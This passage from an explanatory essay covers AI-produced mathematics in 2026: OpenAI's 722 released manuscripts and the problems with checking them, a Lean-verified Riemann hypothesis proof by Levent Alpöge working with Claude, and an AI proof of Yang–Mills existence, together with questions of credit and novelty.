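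The version without an outside force is still in doubt. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on it on 20 November, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not yet released a file of numerical data that others need in order to check a key step.

### Four thousand questions and 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most came from one fixed procedure, and each of these used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

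The release partly addresses Tao's complaint, because it gives the number of problems attempted as well as the number solved. The model produced about one group of publishable results for every eleven problems. This isn't a success rate in the usual sense, since one group can contain several results and OpenAI chose what to publish. The three-hour average also covers only the published results. If each failure took as long, each group required about 32 hours of computing, which is still very little for a research problem. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

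The checking was uneven. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. An independent group of mathematicians that had advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the results. Those 17 manuscripts are a small share of the 722, but few people had checked the work by then, so the count is a poor estimate of how many errors there are.

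Mathematicians complained that they could not understand the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. The mathematician also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination. A language model's reply can't settle whether a result is correct, but a reader who can follow neither the paper nor a Lean proof has few other ways to judge it.

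Unreadable papers also make it hard to judge whether a result is new. In August, OpenAI announced ten results by Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. They needed days with a text of nearly 250 pages to find this out. Checking the October release this way, ten papers at a time, would take more than a few months.

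Some of the newer results overturn what most experts believed. In late October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted limit on how fast any program can solve certain problems. Computer scientists had long relied on the hypothesis in their work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that the estimate's error is as small as possible. Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis the most important open problem in their field. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved it.

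He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The communities also confirmed that the code's final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis, using a statement of it that experts had already vetted.

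No human judge could have checked the proof's 17 million lines in a day, or perhaps at all. Within a week, Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, had cut it to about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the short version and found no errors. He had begun writing out the ideas behind the proof for human readers before the short version appeared, but his 265-page draft still lacks human-readable proofs of several steps.

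Nobody has counted attempts here either. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, so the proof came from one long guided chain of work. By his account, he chose the approach. He had two quite different ideas, one of them already new, that worked together in a much simpler setting, and he steered Claude towards a setting where the same combination might work for the primes. Claude then "far outpaced" him, supplying a long series of steps that included a surprisingly long and crucial chain of mathematical transformations. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) adds that Alpöge is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that he warned his own summary of them might make no sense.

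An earlier attempt suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed when a user asked it to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. It improved a related result instead. The share of the relevant points proven to lie where Riemann expected them rose from 41.6% to 67.2%. The comparison with November is loose, because the model may have improved in between and the August attempt also had some human guidance. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

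Among AI results so far, this proof is the best candidate for containing a new concept. Alpöge says the argument descends from one that the mathematician Stepanov used on a related problem. Stepanov's method relied on something like differentiation, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so the proof uses the chain of transformations instead. Adapting a method to a field where a key part of it seems to be missing is a demanding kind of recombination, closer to Darwin's use of Malthus than to GNoME's swapping of elements. But mathematicians have not yet fully understood the proof, and much of the new idea may be Alpöge's.

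No proof can be a leap in the sense that general relativity was, because a proof's conclusion follows from axioms that everyone already accepts. A proof is more like Einstein's search for the field equations than his 1907 idea, the equivalence principle. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind that proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This large category probably includes much of engineering. It would not have included the equivalence principle in 1907, because there was not yet a theory for calculating what the principle implied for Mercury.

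### A theory that physicists already had

Physics has mostly moved from describing patterns to finding principles that explain them. Kepler described the pattern of the planets' orbits, and Newton explained it with a law that also covered falling apples. Shalyt and colleagues, who proposed testing AI systems on invented worlds, argue that AI's successes in physics have gone the other way, from principles back towards predicting patterns. If AI systems mainly produce better predictions, they are moving away from the kind of discovery that Einstein made.

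The best evidence against this view comes from another Millennium Prize Problem. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework physicists use for electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiment, but nobody had proved that the theory is mathematically sound without approximations. Clay asked for that proof and for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. In October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the first part.

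Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the proof on 10 November. They checked that its roughly one million lines of Lean code correspond to the problem. There is also a 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released and the committee did not claim to understand fully.

This result strengthens the foundations of a theory rather than predicting a new pattern, so not all of AI's successes in physics go in the direction that Shalyt and colleagues describe. But physicists had already written down the principles of Yang–Mills theory in the 1950s. The model showed that these principles are consistent and did not have to propose any of its own.

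The proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped to write Clay's statement of the problem, says Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the AI system did work that people could have done, using an approach that one person had already found. Witten knows of no such approach to the mass gap, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".
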